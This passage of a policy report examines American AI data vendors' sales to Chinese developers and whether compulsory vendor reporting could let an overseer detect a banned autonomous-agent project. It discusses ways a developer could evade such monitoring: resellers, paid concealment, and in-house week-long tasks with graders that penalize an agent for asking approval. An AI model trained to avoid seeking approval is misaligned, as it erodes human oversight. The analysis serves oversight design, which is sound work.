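Job advertisements sometimes reveal a company's suppliers, because the company has to describe the skills it needs. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance advertisement asked for experience with software made for Nvidia's chips, which is good evidence that ByteDance still uses those chips to run its models. Moonshot advertised for someone to buy cloud computing.

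None of the findings identifies a data vendor. An employer hiring someone to manage data purchases has no reason to mention Surge or Mercor, because that person needn't have worked with them before, whereas an engineer who speeds up a model has to know which chip it runs on. Wu and colleagues also hoped to learn whether Chinese developers rent computing power abroad, but found nothing about it.

The advertisements are more informative about what developers are building. Five of the six companies were hiring for work on coding or coding agents. The sixth, MiniMax, had released a model designed for coding agents eight months earlier, so a missing advertisement is weak evidence that a project doesn't exist. But the method is fast enough for an overseer to repeat every week. Wu and colleagues published their findings a day after taking a snapshot of the companies' careers pages.

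Vendors' hiring may be a better guide to their clients. Handshake claimed every frontier lab as a customer in an advertisement for an engineer, and Forbes learned that Mercor had hired a manager to handle its Chinese business. An overseer who saw an advertisement for a job like the one at Mercor would learn which market the vendor was entering, possibly before it had made many sales there, but probably not which companies were buying.

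### The Mercor breach

On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the files allegedly included source code, video interviews and experts' personal details, and copies were on offer for $1 million. Mercor told Fortune that it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services, and that outside specialists were investigating.

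Within days of the breach, Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, which revealed that Meta had been a client. It is less clear whether Meta still is one. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, while 茄子 wrote that the pause was still in force.

Little else about Mercor's clients was confirmed. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, and some accounts of the stolen files listed Apple and Amazon among the clients. Kannegieter noted that outsiders didn't know how much of the material was training data and how much was information about the experts. Stolen files could in principle be as complete as the vendor's own records, but an overseer can't count on getting them and would have to trust that criminals hadn't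 altered them.

### Early signs of sales to Chinese developers

Some American data companies have been open about their business in China. In June 2025, the founder of Sapien AI, based in San Francisco, told Feng (2025), a reporter for NPR, that Chinese demand had grown after DeepSeek released its chatbot. Sapien had about 60 employees in China labelling maps of Chinese streets. Hovde lists reasons for such companies to set up there, including low-interest loans and cheap office space from the Chinese government. Vendors of expert tasks for training agents, a very different product from labelled street maps, were much less open.

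In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that they thought Surge was selling to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to its environments had played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They offered no documents or witnesses for the sales. They argued that when a developer advertises that its model makes better spreadsheets or slides, the improvement comes from extra reinforcement learning. That may well be true, but it doesn't show who supplied the environments, because a developer can make its own, as Xiaomi does.

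Four months later, Nathan Lambert reported evidence that seemed to contradict them. He had toured Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, and wrote in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) that they preferred to build their reinforcement-learning data rather than buy it. *The data industry is still immature* attributes this preference to the poor quality of what vendors sell, and adds that ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams.

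An overseer who read both accounts in May 2026 could reasonably, but mistakenly, have concluded that Chinese developers bought very little from American vendors. A developer can make most of its tasks itself and still spend tens of millions of dollars on the rest. Lambert also visited six organizations in 36 hours, and his hosts had little reason to volunteer the names of their American suppliers.

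### The Forbes investigation

Forbes published its investigation on August 5, 2026. According to Roko's Basilisk's account of it, sales teams from the large American vendors went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul and found Chinese developers waiting with lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent's list covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Forbes reported that AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet executives from AI developers.

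Mercor declined to comment, and Surge and AfterQuery said they don't disclose their customers. None of the three denied selling to Chinese developers. The sales were lawful, so the companies had no legal reason to deny them.

The investigation's best-known estimate is that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The executives would know what their own companies spent, but presumably had to estimate spending by the other four. If the entrepreneurs sell to these developers, they benefit when the market looks large. They also aren't independent sources if both were repeating the same executives' estimate.

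The figure is still believable. It is about $83 million per developer, a twelfth of the roughly $1 billion that Lord, Handshake's chief executive, estimated for each leading AI company. It would also be about 8 percent of the combined revenue of the nine vendors whose revenue is roughly known, which fits Kourabi and Patel's view that most of the vendors' revenue comes from Western developers.

Only about 15 to 18 percent of the estimated $500 million can be traced to particular vendors. Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was probably between $307 million (half of its first-half total, since it was growing) and $500 million (three months at June's rate). Two percent of that is $6–10 million, or $25–40 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives $75–90 million a year. AfterQuery's figure is a minimum, so the true share may be higher.

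The estimate soon appeared in many other places, which made it look better supported than it was. Dagher used it, and so did King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026), a New York Post article that named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as sellers. None of the four replied to the Post. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), a response in Chinese state media, repeated the Post's account and pointed out that one of the vendors got only about 2 percent of its revenue from China. It drew on the Post and added no Chinese evidence. The estimate in all these articles came from Forbes, so an overseer would be wrong to count them as separate confirmations.

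### ChinaTalk's nine vendors

The fullest list of sellers came from the newsletter ChinaTalk on November 11, 2026. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk's investigation linked nine companies to work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk warned that the work and the evidence varied from company to company. A company on the list did not necessarily sell reinforcement-learning environments.

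ChinaTalk was most specific about Mercor, reporting that data it had reviewed indicated that the company sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had already described messages suggesting that Mercor and an Alibaba employee had arranged purchases, but hadn't said what Alibaba was buying. Neither report gives a price, quantity or date.

| Vendor | What reporters found | Vendor's response |
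|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Environments sold to Alibaba (EconoTimes); about 2% of second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers (Roko's Basilisk) | Declined to comment in August; confirmed having Chinese clients in December |
| Surge AI | Believed to sell environments to Moonshot and Z.ai (Kourabi and Patel); chief executive met Chinese developers (Roko's Basilisk) | Doesn't disclose customers |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue from China (Roko's Basilisk) | Doesn't disclose customers |
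| Turing | Did business with Chinese developers (King, EconoTimes) | Didn't reply to the Post |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Some connection with work for Chinese developers (EconoTimes) | – |

A dash means these sources give no response.

All four vendors in the Post's article are also on ChinaTalk's list. This overlap is only weak evidence that the two lists missed few vendors, because ChinaTalk may not have compiled its list independently. It had three months to read Forbes and follow up the same names.

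The list also covers only part of what Chinese developers can buy from abroad. The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* is about Appen, an Australian company. An overseer who watched only American vendors would miss its sales to Chinese developers.

An outsider could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Mercor's clients from its own publications. On September 1, Mercor published a guide describing how it used 1,928 expert tasks to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Without ChinaTalk's data, the guide would be weak evidence that Alibaba was a client. Mercor doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba in it, and a vendor that wants to advertise its tasks needs a strong model it can train without permission. Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models.

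### The dispute over Mercor's sales

In early December 2026, founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to a Forbes article summarized in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 2026). Their most serious accusation was that Mercor had sold data belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

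Competitors are well placed to know about each other's sales because the same buyers approach all of them, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. In February, Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) described Mercor recruiters making large offers to micro1's employees, and Mercor had gained work when clients left Scale. Scale's criticism is at least consistent with its own conduct, since Roko's Basilisk reports that Scale walked away from a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds. Neither Scale nor micro1 is on ChinaTalk's list.

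The accusers were right that Mercor sold to China, but Forbes had reported this four months earlier. The dispute added Foody's confirmation, which is better evidence than anything the accusers said.

The accusation about OpenAI's and Anthropic's data is much harder to judge. According to Roko's Basilisk, vendors develop their methods on custom projects for American developers and then use them to make standard datasets for several buyers. A Chinese developer could therefore benefit from what Mercor learned while working for OpenAI without receiving any file that OpenAI had paid for. The accusers might call that selling OpenAI's expertise, but Foody could still truthfully deny handing over OpenAI's data. Only a comparison of the tasks delivered to each client could settle this, and no outsider has published one.

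Foody's figure of less than 1 percent is at most half of what Forbes reported for the second quarter. Both figures could be true. Mercor had told investors it expected its annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and 1 percent of that is $28 million, so its Chinese sales could have stayed at about $25 million a year while the rest of the business grew. Those sales could also have fallen after the publicity, or the two figures could count different customers. In late November, however, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as clients. If so, the small percentage doesn't reflect how much Mercor wants their business.

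### How long the trade went unreported

Z.ai released GLM-4.6 at the end of September 2025. If Kourabi and Patel are right that Surge's environments helped to train it, Surge was selling to Z.ai by then. Their article appeared at least three months after the release, the Forbes investigation at least ten months after, and ChinaTalk's list more than 13 months after. The trade may have begun earlier, since ByteDance was trying to buy from Scale in 2024 and, according to Roko's Basilisk, Scale's rivals kept selling after Scale withdrew. The delay between the first sales and a detailed public account was therefore at least ten months and may have been two years or more.

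By comparison, a vendor required to report its clients every quarter, with a month to prepare each report, would disclose a sale within about four months. Moonshot and Z.ai each released a new flagship model in the period before Forbes published, so a ten-month delay is long enough for a developer to finish training and start selling the system an overseer was worried about.

Reporting was also concentrated in the months after the Forbes investigation in August. Between Kourabi and Patel's article in January and that investigation, hardly anyone wrote about the sales, and the most prominent visitor to Chinese developers suggested that the developers bought little. After August, American politicians took up the subject, and *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered another critical report in October. ChinaTalk's investigation and the dispute between Mercor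 and its rivals followed. Competition with China is a major political issue in the United States, which gave reporters a reason to keep investigating. A medium-sized American developer buying the same tasks would attract much less interest.

### What remains unknown about the products

An overseer would care more about what the vendors sold than about the total price, but there is less public evidence about what they sold. The $500 million covers all kinds of data services, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. Some of the money may have paid for simple labelling, and some bought ready-made datasets, which Forbes said could shorten the time Chinese developers spend testing different training approaches. ChinaTalk reported that vendors may also adapt or reuse environments, so some of the material could resemble what American developers had ordered earlier.

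Mercor's sale to Alibaba is the only one for which both the buyer and the product are known with some confidence. Even if Alibaba accounted for all of Mercor's Chinese revenue, its purchases would be at most 8 percent of the estimated $500 million.

ChinaTalk suggested that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military as well as civilian uses, but its investigation didn't establish that any vendor had sold such environments to China. It also cautioned that training on ordinary programming tasks doesn't necessarily teach a model to attack computer systems. Tencent's list shows that at least one Chinese developer wanted cybersecurity data, but not that a vendor supplied it.

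Tencent's list is still the most useful disclosure in the affair for an overseer concerned with autonomous agents. Unlike a revenue figure, a request that combines finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI gives some idea of what Tencent hopes to build. Vendors receive requests like this all the time, and Forbes happened to learn about one of them.

### Whether public evidence could replace compulsory records

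Public evidence has been enough to identify many of the vendors' clients. An overseer who had collected all of it by December 2026 would know the main US customers of Mercor and Surge. The overseer would also have strong reason to think that Alibaba bought from Mercor, and weaker reason to think that Moonshot and Z.ai bought from Surge. Premise 3, that an overseer can identify the vendors' clients, therefore holds to some extent even if the overseer has no legal powers.

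But the companies that outsiders identified were all well known, and their purchases were legal, so they had no need for shell companies or false names. If governments restricted the building of autonomous general agents, a developer that broke the rules would try much harder to hide its purchases, and a vendor that knew would have a stronger reason to stay quiet than Surge or Mercor had. The Chinese sales took at least ten months to come out in any detail, even though the sellers risked only embarrassment.

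Public evidence also can't rule out a purchase. If no reporter has written about a particular developer buying long, unsupervised tasks in many occupations, the developer may not have bought them, or nobody may have looked. Under a compulsory scheme, every vendor would have to tell the overseer whether it had sold the developer such tasks, and the overseer could punish an omission as a false statement.

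Reporters, competitors and former employees would still be useful for checking what vendors reported. If Mercor had filed a client list that left out Alibaba, ChinaTalk's article would have given the overseer a reason to demand Mercor's contracts. Without compulsory records, readers had to wait for Mercor's chief executive to respond to the article, and he gave a percentage but didn't name any clients.

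## Who could require vendors to report, and whether they would comply

No American law requires data vendors to tell the government who all their clients are or what those clients order. Premise 4, that an overseer can make the vendors report truthfully, therefore depends on rules that nobody has written yet. The two fullest proposals would expand the Commerce Department's knowledge of the industry and bring training data under an existing Justice Department programme. Both aim to protect American data and technology from foreign rivals, above all China, and neither would check whether an American developer was building a general agent.

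### Commerce Department knowledge and investment filings

Hovde wrote the earlier proposal mainly for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He warns that trade secrets could be stolen through investments in vendors, and that American developers could come to depend on vendors that a rival country controls. Such a vendor could withhold data or slip errors into it.

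The bureau would first work with the Treasury and other agencies to build a knowledge base of the important vendors, their investors and their partnerships. The list of vendors and customers that Hovde published with the white paper could serve as a first draft. The government would then require foreigners who invest in American vendors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews such deals for security risks. Hovde thinks that covering every vendor would require a rule change, but that new guidance might be enough where a vendor's data trains models for national security or critical infrastructure. Officials would review the filings together, because several investments that seem harmless individually might show that a foreign government was trying to dominate one type of data.

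An overseer could learn from these filings who owns a vendor, but not who buys from it. A Chinese fund would have to file if it bought 10 percent of Surge, but a Chinese developer could buy $50 million worth of tasks from Surge without filing. Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI wouldn't have required a filing either, because Meta is American.

Hovde acknowledges that much of what vendors sell abroad is outside the bureau's authority. The exceptions might be datasets that contain export-controlled know-how and the software that vendors sell with their data. For these, Hovde wants the bureau to get to know the vendors, learn about their overseas operations and consider new controls.

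Existing export controls may already cover some vendors' sales. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to send American software to a company on that list. If Surge sold Z.ai an environment that copies an office program, as Kourabi and Patel's account suggests, the sale might have needed a licence, depending on how the department classifies environments. It is even less clear how the department would treat a set of written tasks.

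### Extending the Data Security Program

Dagher's proposal builds on Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed in February 2024 to keep Americans' personal data from hostile governments. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) contains the detailed rules, known as the Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025. They ban some transactions outright and allow others if the parties meet security requirements.

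The Justice Department wrote these rules because its other powers didn't cover ordinary sales of data. CFIUS reviews only certain investments, one at a time. The government's powers over foreign communications technology mainly concern what Americans acquire from abroad, rather than the data they sell. These are two of the main legal tools in Hovde's white paper, and neither can be used to control a vendor's sales to China.

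The programme applies to buyers from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, a guide for the college's staff, explains that the programme also covers foreign companies in which such buyers own at least half. This test applies at each link in a chain of ownership. If a Chinese developer owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 50 percent of a startup in Malaysia, the programme covers the startup, even though the developer's effective share of it is only 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5). If the developer owned 49 percent of the holding company, the programme would cover neither company unless the Justice Department designated it by name.

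The programme doesn't cover an order for spreadsheet tasks because the tasks don't contain sensitive personal data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025) limits the term to identifiers, precise locations, biometric data, biological data such as genomes, health data and financial data about people. It excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, such as a pivot-table task about an invented company's sales, even if the data is a trade secret. A simulated hospital might be covered if it were built from thousands of real patients' records, but not if its patients were invented.

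Dagher wants the president to close this gap with another order declaring an emergency over the sale of AI development services to China and the programme's other target countries. The Justice Department would then write a rule listing the services it covers, from experts' written reasoning to reinforcement-learning environments, and the Chinese developers that may not buy them. It would update both lists as the industry changed. Before selling to any other buyer, vendors would have to establish who owns the buyer and what the data will train, which is called a *know-your-customer duty*. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

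Under this rule, an American vendor would have to refuse an order for 300 spreadsheet tasks from a listed developer. If an unfamiliar company in Singapore placed the order, the vendor would have to check who owned it and refuse if a listed developer held a controlling stake. An independent reseller would be much harder to catch. Its ownership records would show no listed developer in control, so the vendor would have to notice that a company with no models of its own was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on training tasks.

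Resellers are a realistic problem because intermediaries are common in the Chinese data trade. A Huxiu article describes a 5-million-yuan order (roughly $740,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the price at the bottom of the chain was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. A firm near the bottom knows only the company directly above it, so an American vendor that took this kind of subcontracted work could honestly report the wrong client.

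The Data Security Program also has rules on keeping records, reporting on demand and reporting prohibited deals that a seller has rejected. Dagher would reuse much of the programme's structure but doesn't specify these parts. Reports of rejected deals would be particularly useful for monitoring. If a listed developer asked for tasks in finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, as Tencent reportedly did, the Justice Department would learn of the request even though no sale took place. But the developer would probably stop asking after a few refusals.

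### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and later broadened, bars the president from using the emergency-powers law to regulate "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A vendor could argue that an accountant's written explanation of a pivot table is informational material, just as a textbook chapter is.

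Dagher proposes regulating a service instead of a publication. The rule would apply to data that a vendor designs to a customer's specification, but not to environments or datasets open to the general public. Treasury's sanctions rules make a similar distinction, since their exemption doesn't cover works that don't yet exist when the parties make their deal. An order for 300 custom tasks fits this description well, because the client is paying experts to write something new.

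The rule doesn't fit ready-made datasets well, and Chinese developers buy those too. A vendor could guess what Chinese developers want, have the tasks written in advance and offer them to anyone who will pay $1 million. Dagher doesn't explain whether such a product would count as available to the public. A court might well decide that it would, and the rule would then mainly stop custom work.

This weakness affects a sales ban more than a reporting duty. Requiring a vendor to disclose that it sold a dataset doesn't prevent the buyer from reading the data, so a court would have less reason to see the rule as a restriction on information. But bans and reporting duties are hard to separate under the emergency-powers law, because the Berman Amendment limits indirect regulation as well as outright bans. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new reporting statute.

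### McCaul's demand and the Chinese response

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has suggested using government contracts as leverage instead. In August 2026 he told the New York Post that vendors must choose between Chinese clients and the US government, but his quoted words are narrower. He said a government contractor "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" improve its AI. This would cover Tencent, which the Pentagon designated in January 2025, but not every Chinese developer.

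How much pressure this puts on a vendor depends on how much it earns from the US government and from Chinese customers. According to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Surge had only small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July. AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and an outside estimate in April put its total at about $100 million a year. It would be unlikely to give up perhaps half its business for a small federal contract. Scale AI, which has had much larger military contracts, reportedly walked away from a deal with ByteDance. That is consistent with McCaul's approach working on vendors that depend on the Pentagon, though one company is not much evidence.

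观察者网 accused McCaul of hyping an AI race. It reported no official reply to him but repeated Beijing's general position that AI shouldn't be reserved for great powers or become a contest between them. Global Times argued that such pressure would damage American companies' reputation, because foreign partners would fear that Washington could force them to drop bigger overseas customers next. It also claimed that American restrictions have made China more determined to become self-reliant. China may be considering its own controls. Dagher cites reports that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting exports of important training data.

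Congress has since paid more attention to the vendors but done little about them. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation, announced in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). As part of one of their five findings, the committees concluded that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. But the companies that the Homeland Security Committee names as subjects of its document requests are Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, which it questioned about using Chinese models. The headings of its recommendations cover topics such as sharing information about threats and punishing the illicit copying of American models, but none mentions data vendors. No bill or proposed rule on vendors'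 sales appears to have followed by early December.

### Why these proposals would miss a domestic agent project

The proposals treat the same order very differently depending on who places it.

| Transaction | Hovde's investment filings | Dagher's rule | McCaul's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese fund buys 10% of an American vendor | The investor files | Not covered | Not covered |
| A listed Chinese developer orders 300 spreadsheet tasks | No filing | Banned | The vendor risks its government contracts if the Pentagon has designated the developer |
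| OpenAI orders the same 300 tasks | No filing | The vendor checks the owner and the use | Not covered |
| OpenAI orders long, unsupervised tasks in 40 occupations | No filing | The vendor checks the owner and the use | Not covered |

An overseer enforcing a ban on autonomous general agents would care most about distinguishing the orders in the last two rows, but all three proposals treat them alike. Dagher's know-your-customer duty comes closest to being useful, because it would apply to American buyers too. But it is meant to find hidden Chinese owners, so a vendor could probably satisfy it by recording that OpenAI was the buyer and would use the tasks to train a language model.

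The legal basis is also wrong for domestic oversight. The emergency-powers law concerns property in which foreigners have an interest, and a sale from Mercor to Anthropic ordinarily involves no such interest. The government might defend checks on American buyers as a way to stop them passing data to China, but it would be much harder to defend using the resulting records to find out what Anthropic was building.

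An overseer would therefore need another source of authority. The 2023 executive order that made developers report very large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that presidents have used to gather information from industry. A president could perhaps use a similar order to question vendors, but the next president could revoke it, as happened to the 2023 order. A ban on general agents would almost certainly need its own statute, and Congress could put the vendors' reporting duty in the same law.

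### What a domestic rule would have to record

Such a law would have to require more than a customer list, because it is already well known that OpenAI and Anthropic buy from these vendors. The most useful details are about the work itself, and vendors don't know all of them.

| Item | What it would tell the overseer | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that will train on the material, and its parent | Which developer's orders to combine | The vendor, unless an intermediary placed the order |
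| Occupations, software and length of the tasks | How broad the work is and how long the model must work alone | The vendor |
| Whether the grader rewards or penalizes asking for approval | Whether the agent is meant to work without supervision | The vendor, if it writes the grader |
| Training or evaluation | Whether the client is building the ability or testing for it | The client |
| Custom, ready-made or hourly work | How closely the order reflects the client's own plans | The vendor |
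| Earlier orders that this one extends | Whether the client's aims are growing | The vendor, for its own sales |

A report on the spreadsheet order might list one occupation, one program, tasks of about an hour and a grader that deducts points when the model changes a forecast without approval. An overseer could file that report without further action. If reports on the same developer's next orders listed 30 occupations, week-long projects and a grader that deducts points when the model asks questions, the overseer would have reason to inspect the developer.

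Clients would have to declare the items that only they know, and the law would need to punish false declarations by either clients or vendors. It would also need to require vendors to keep specifications and graders for several years so that inspectors could check the declarations against them. Someone with technical knowledge would have to read the reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, already tests the abilities of AI models and might be better suited to this than the Justice Department's lawyers.

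A reporting rule would also need to define "vendor" carefully. Huxiu describes the founder of a profitable app company who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend instead urged the founder to sell the app's records of user behaviour. A company like that could supply thousands of recorded trajectories without calling itself a data vendor. The duty to report should depend on what a company sells and to whom, rather than on its industry.

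### Few customers but many contracts

Vendors meet some of the conditions for effective gatekeepers unusually well. Dagher argues that know-your-customer checks would be manageable because a vendor serves a handful of well-known companies, whereas an AI developer may have millions of users. A company with Mercor's revenue can easily check a dozen clients thoroughly, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars would easily cover a lawyer's fee for examining the buyer.

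Vendors have many more contracts than clients. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers at AI developers often make their own deals with data startups, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. But OpenAI manages its vendors through a central data team. A vendor might have eight contracts with one developer under eight project names, and the researcher who signed one might not know about the others. Requiring the parent company's legal name on every report would solve most of this problem.

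Small contracts can also quickly take a startup from nothing to $10 million in annualized revenue, according to The Information. If a reporting rule exempted vendors with sales below $10 million and used the previous year's accounts, a new vendor could supply a developer for more than a year before it had to report anything. A threshold based on the latest quarter would shorten that delay.

### Whether vendors could move abroad

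The leading vendors are American, so a US law would reach most of the known trade. But the business is easier to move than a chip factory because its main assets are software and relationships with experts and clients. Mercor plans to open an Asian office, the Australian company Appen already serves Chinese developers, and Hovde expects Indian vendors to grow. In China, startups such as Copula Lab and Humanlaya have joined UniPat in seeking investors.

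Opening a foreign office wouldn't free Mercor from American law, because rules issued under emergency powers also bind American companies' overseas branches. To escape them, Mercor would have to become a foreign company, which would be difficult because its largest clients, its investors and many of its experts are American. More likely, a foreign competitor would take the business Mercor gave up.

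A vendor's location matters much more for monitoring sales to Chinese developers than for domestic oversight. An American law can't make a Chinese vendor report what it sells to Alibaba. But it could forbid OpenAI to buy from any vendor that doesn't report, wherever the vendor is based. OpenAI can't easily leave the country, so a vendor that wanted its business would have to file reports even from Bangalore or Sydney. The overseer would still have difficulty inspecting its records there.

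### Dependence on the clients they would report

Vendors have a strong reason to protect their clients. Mercor gets about 91 percent of its revenue from model developers, and a client that felt betrayed could take its orders elsewhere. How tempted a vendor is to protect a client depends on its profit margins and the penalties. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as experts' pay, was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

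Suppose a developer secretly breaking the ban offers Mercor a $100 million order on the condition that Mercor not report it. Mercor would make about $33 million in profit. Under the emergency-powers law, the maximum civil penalty for a large transaction is twice its value, so Mercor would risk a $200 million penalty if Congress copied that figure. Considering only the money, concealment would pay if the chance of being caught was below 16.5 percent (33 ÷ 200). If refusing would also lose Mercor four more years of similar orders, $165 million in profit would be at stake, and concealment would pay if the chance of being caught was below 82.5 percent (165 ÷ 200).

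This calculation leaves out criminal charges, which would make executives personally liable, and the damage to a vendor's reputation. It also assumes the worst case for a vendor that follows the law, in which competitors can ignore the law and offer the client the same secrecy. If every vendor had to report, Mercor would risk less by refusing the client's request, because the client would gain little by switching from one honest vendor to another.

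Routine reports would also strain a vendor's relationship with its clients less than accusations would. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, whatever they think of the customer, and must separately report transactions that look suspicious. A vendor that filed the same form for every client wouldn't have to accuse anyone. The overseer would decide which orders needed explaining, which also makes sense because the vendor sees only part of what the client buys.

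A vendor's chance of being caught would depend partly on whether people inside the company report it. Dagher points out that an existing law offers whistleblowers who report violations of emergency-powers rules 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, paid from a $300 million fund. A $10 million penalty would earn a whistleblower $1 million to $3 million, a life-changing sum for most contractors. The leading vendors each employ tens of thousands of contractors.

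Most contractors know their client only by a code name, so few could report an illegal sale to China. Salespeople, project managers and accountants would make better informants. Contractors could be more useful under a ban on general agents, because they write the tasks and could notice a grader that penalizes a model for asking permission. Congress would have to extend whistleblower rewards to cover that ban, because the current scheme probably doesn't apply to domestic violations.

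Competitors might also report violations. Mercor's rivals publicly criticized its Chinese sales even though those were apparently legal, and vendors that had lost an order would have even more reason to report an illegal sale.

### Confidentiality contracts and pooled secrets

Developers' contracts forbid vendors from revealing what the developers order. This seriously hinders voluntary cooperation, such as the relationships that Hovde wants the Commerce Department to build. A vendor that described its clients' projects to an official could lose those clients and face a lawsuit. A legal duty to report would largely remove this problem, because a private contract can't excuse a company from obeying the law, and confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. However, clients might respond by telling vendors less, which would leave vendors with less to report.

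The more lasting objection is that a government archive would pool rival developers' plans, and agencies might not be able to protect it. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies haven't kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

The vendors already hold these secrets, so the archive would give thieves another target but no new information. The overseer could also leave the records with the vendors and demand them when needed, as under the Data Security Program, instead of keeping a permanent archive. It could ask every vendor about one developer, compare the answers and then delete them. That would expose one company's plans at a time, but the overseer would need a reason to choose that developer. A brief routine filing on every large order could provide one.

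## Whether developers could do without the vendors

Requiring a filing on every large order helps an overseer only while developers keep placing orders. Premise 5 is that developers cannot easily do without the vendors, and premise 6 is that the method still works after developers learn about it. Both depend on what a developer would lose by no longer using the vendors. The vendors save developers a lot of time and trouble, especially outside programming, but a rich developer with a strong reason to hide could probably manage without them.

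### Switching vendors and leaving them

Google's and OpenAI's moves away from Scale AI show that a developer can drop even a large vendor. That matters little to an overseer if the replacement also files reports, because the developer's orders will appear in the replacement's records. To avoid being monitored this way, the developer would have to get its tasks from a source that doesn't report, such as its own staff or a foreign vendor.

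Easy switching is therefore poor evidence that developers don't need vendors. A household that can choose among five electricity companies still needs electricity.

A developer can also stop using vendors for only some of its work. It could keep buying ordinary office tasks while its own staff wrote the week-long projects and the graders that penalize asking for help. This may be worse for an overseer than a complete departure, because the vendors' records would continue and look normal.

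### The case for dependence

Quality control is the strongest reason to think developers need vendors. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs described the daily problem of keeping contractors motivated and making sure they don't get a chatbot to do the job. Another founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could make tasks that were good enough.

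According to Huxiu, the 5-million-yuan Chinese order that passed through many subcontractors was for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. Buyers of such data usually check only 3 to 5 percent of it, so the subcontractors did the first 5 percent carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer checks the first items instead of a random sample, which suggests that some developers are not very good at quality control themselves.

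Vendors also have experts ready to start. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys". According to Dagher, Mercor assembled 256 professionals for a single set of evaluation tasks, and each spent five to ten days building simulated companies. That is 1,280 to 2,560 working days, or roughly five to ten years of one person's work. A developer doing the same would have to recruit 256 consultants, bankers and lawyers for a week or two each, whereas Mercor can send them on to its next client. In a podcast interview published by 钛媒体, a Scale AI researcher said that full-time staff are more capable but less flexible, while a crowd of contractors is flexible but uneven. A developer that replaced its vendors would have to choose between the two.

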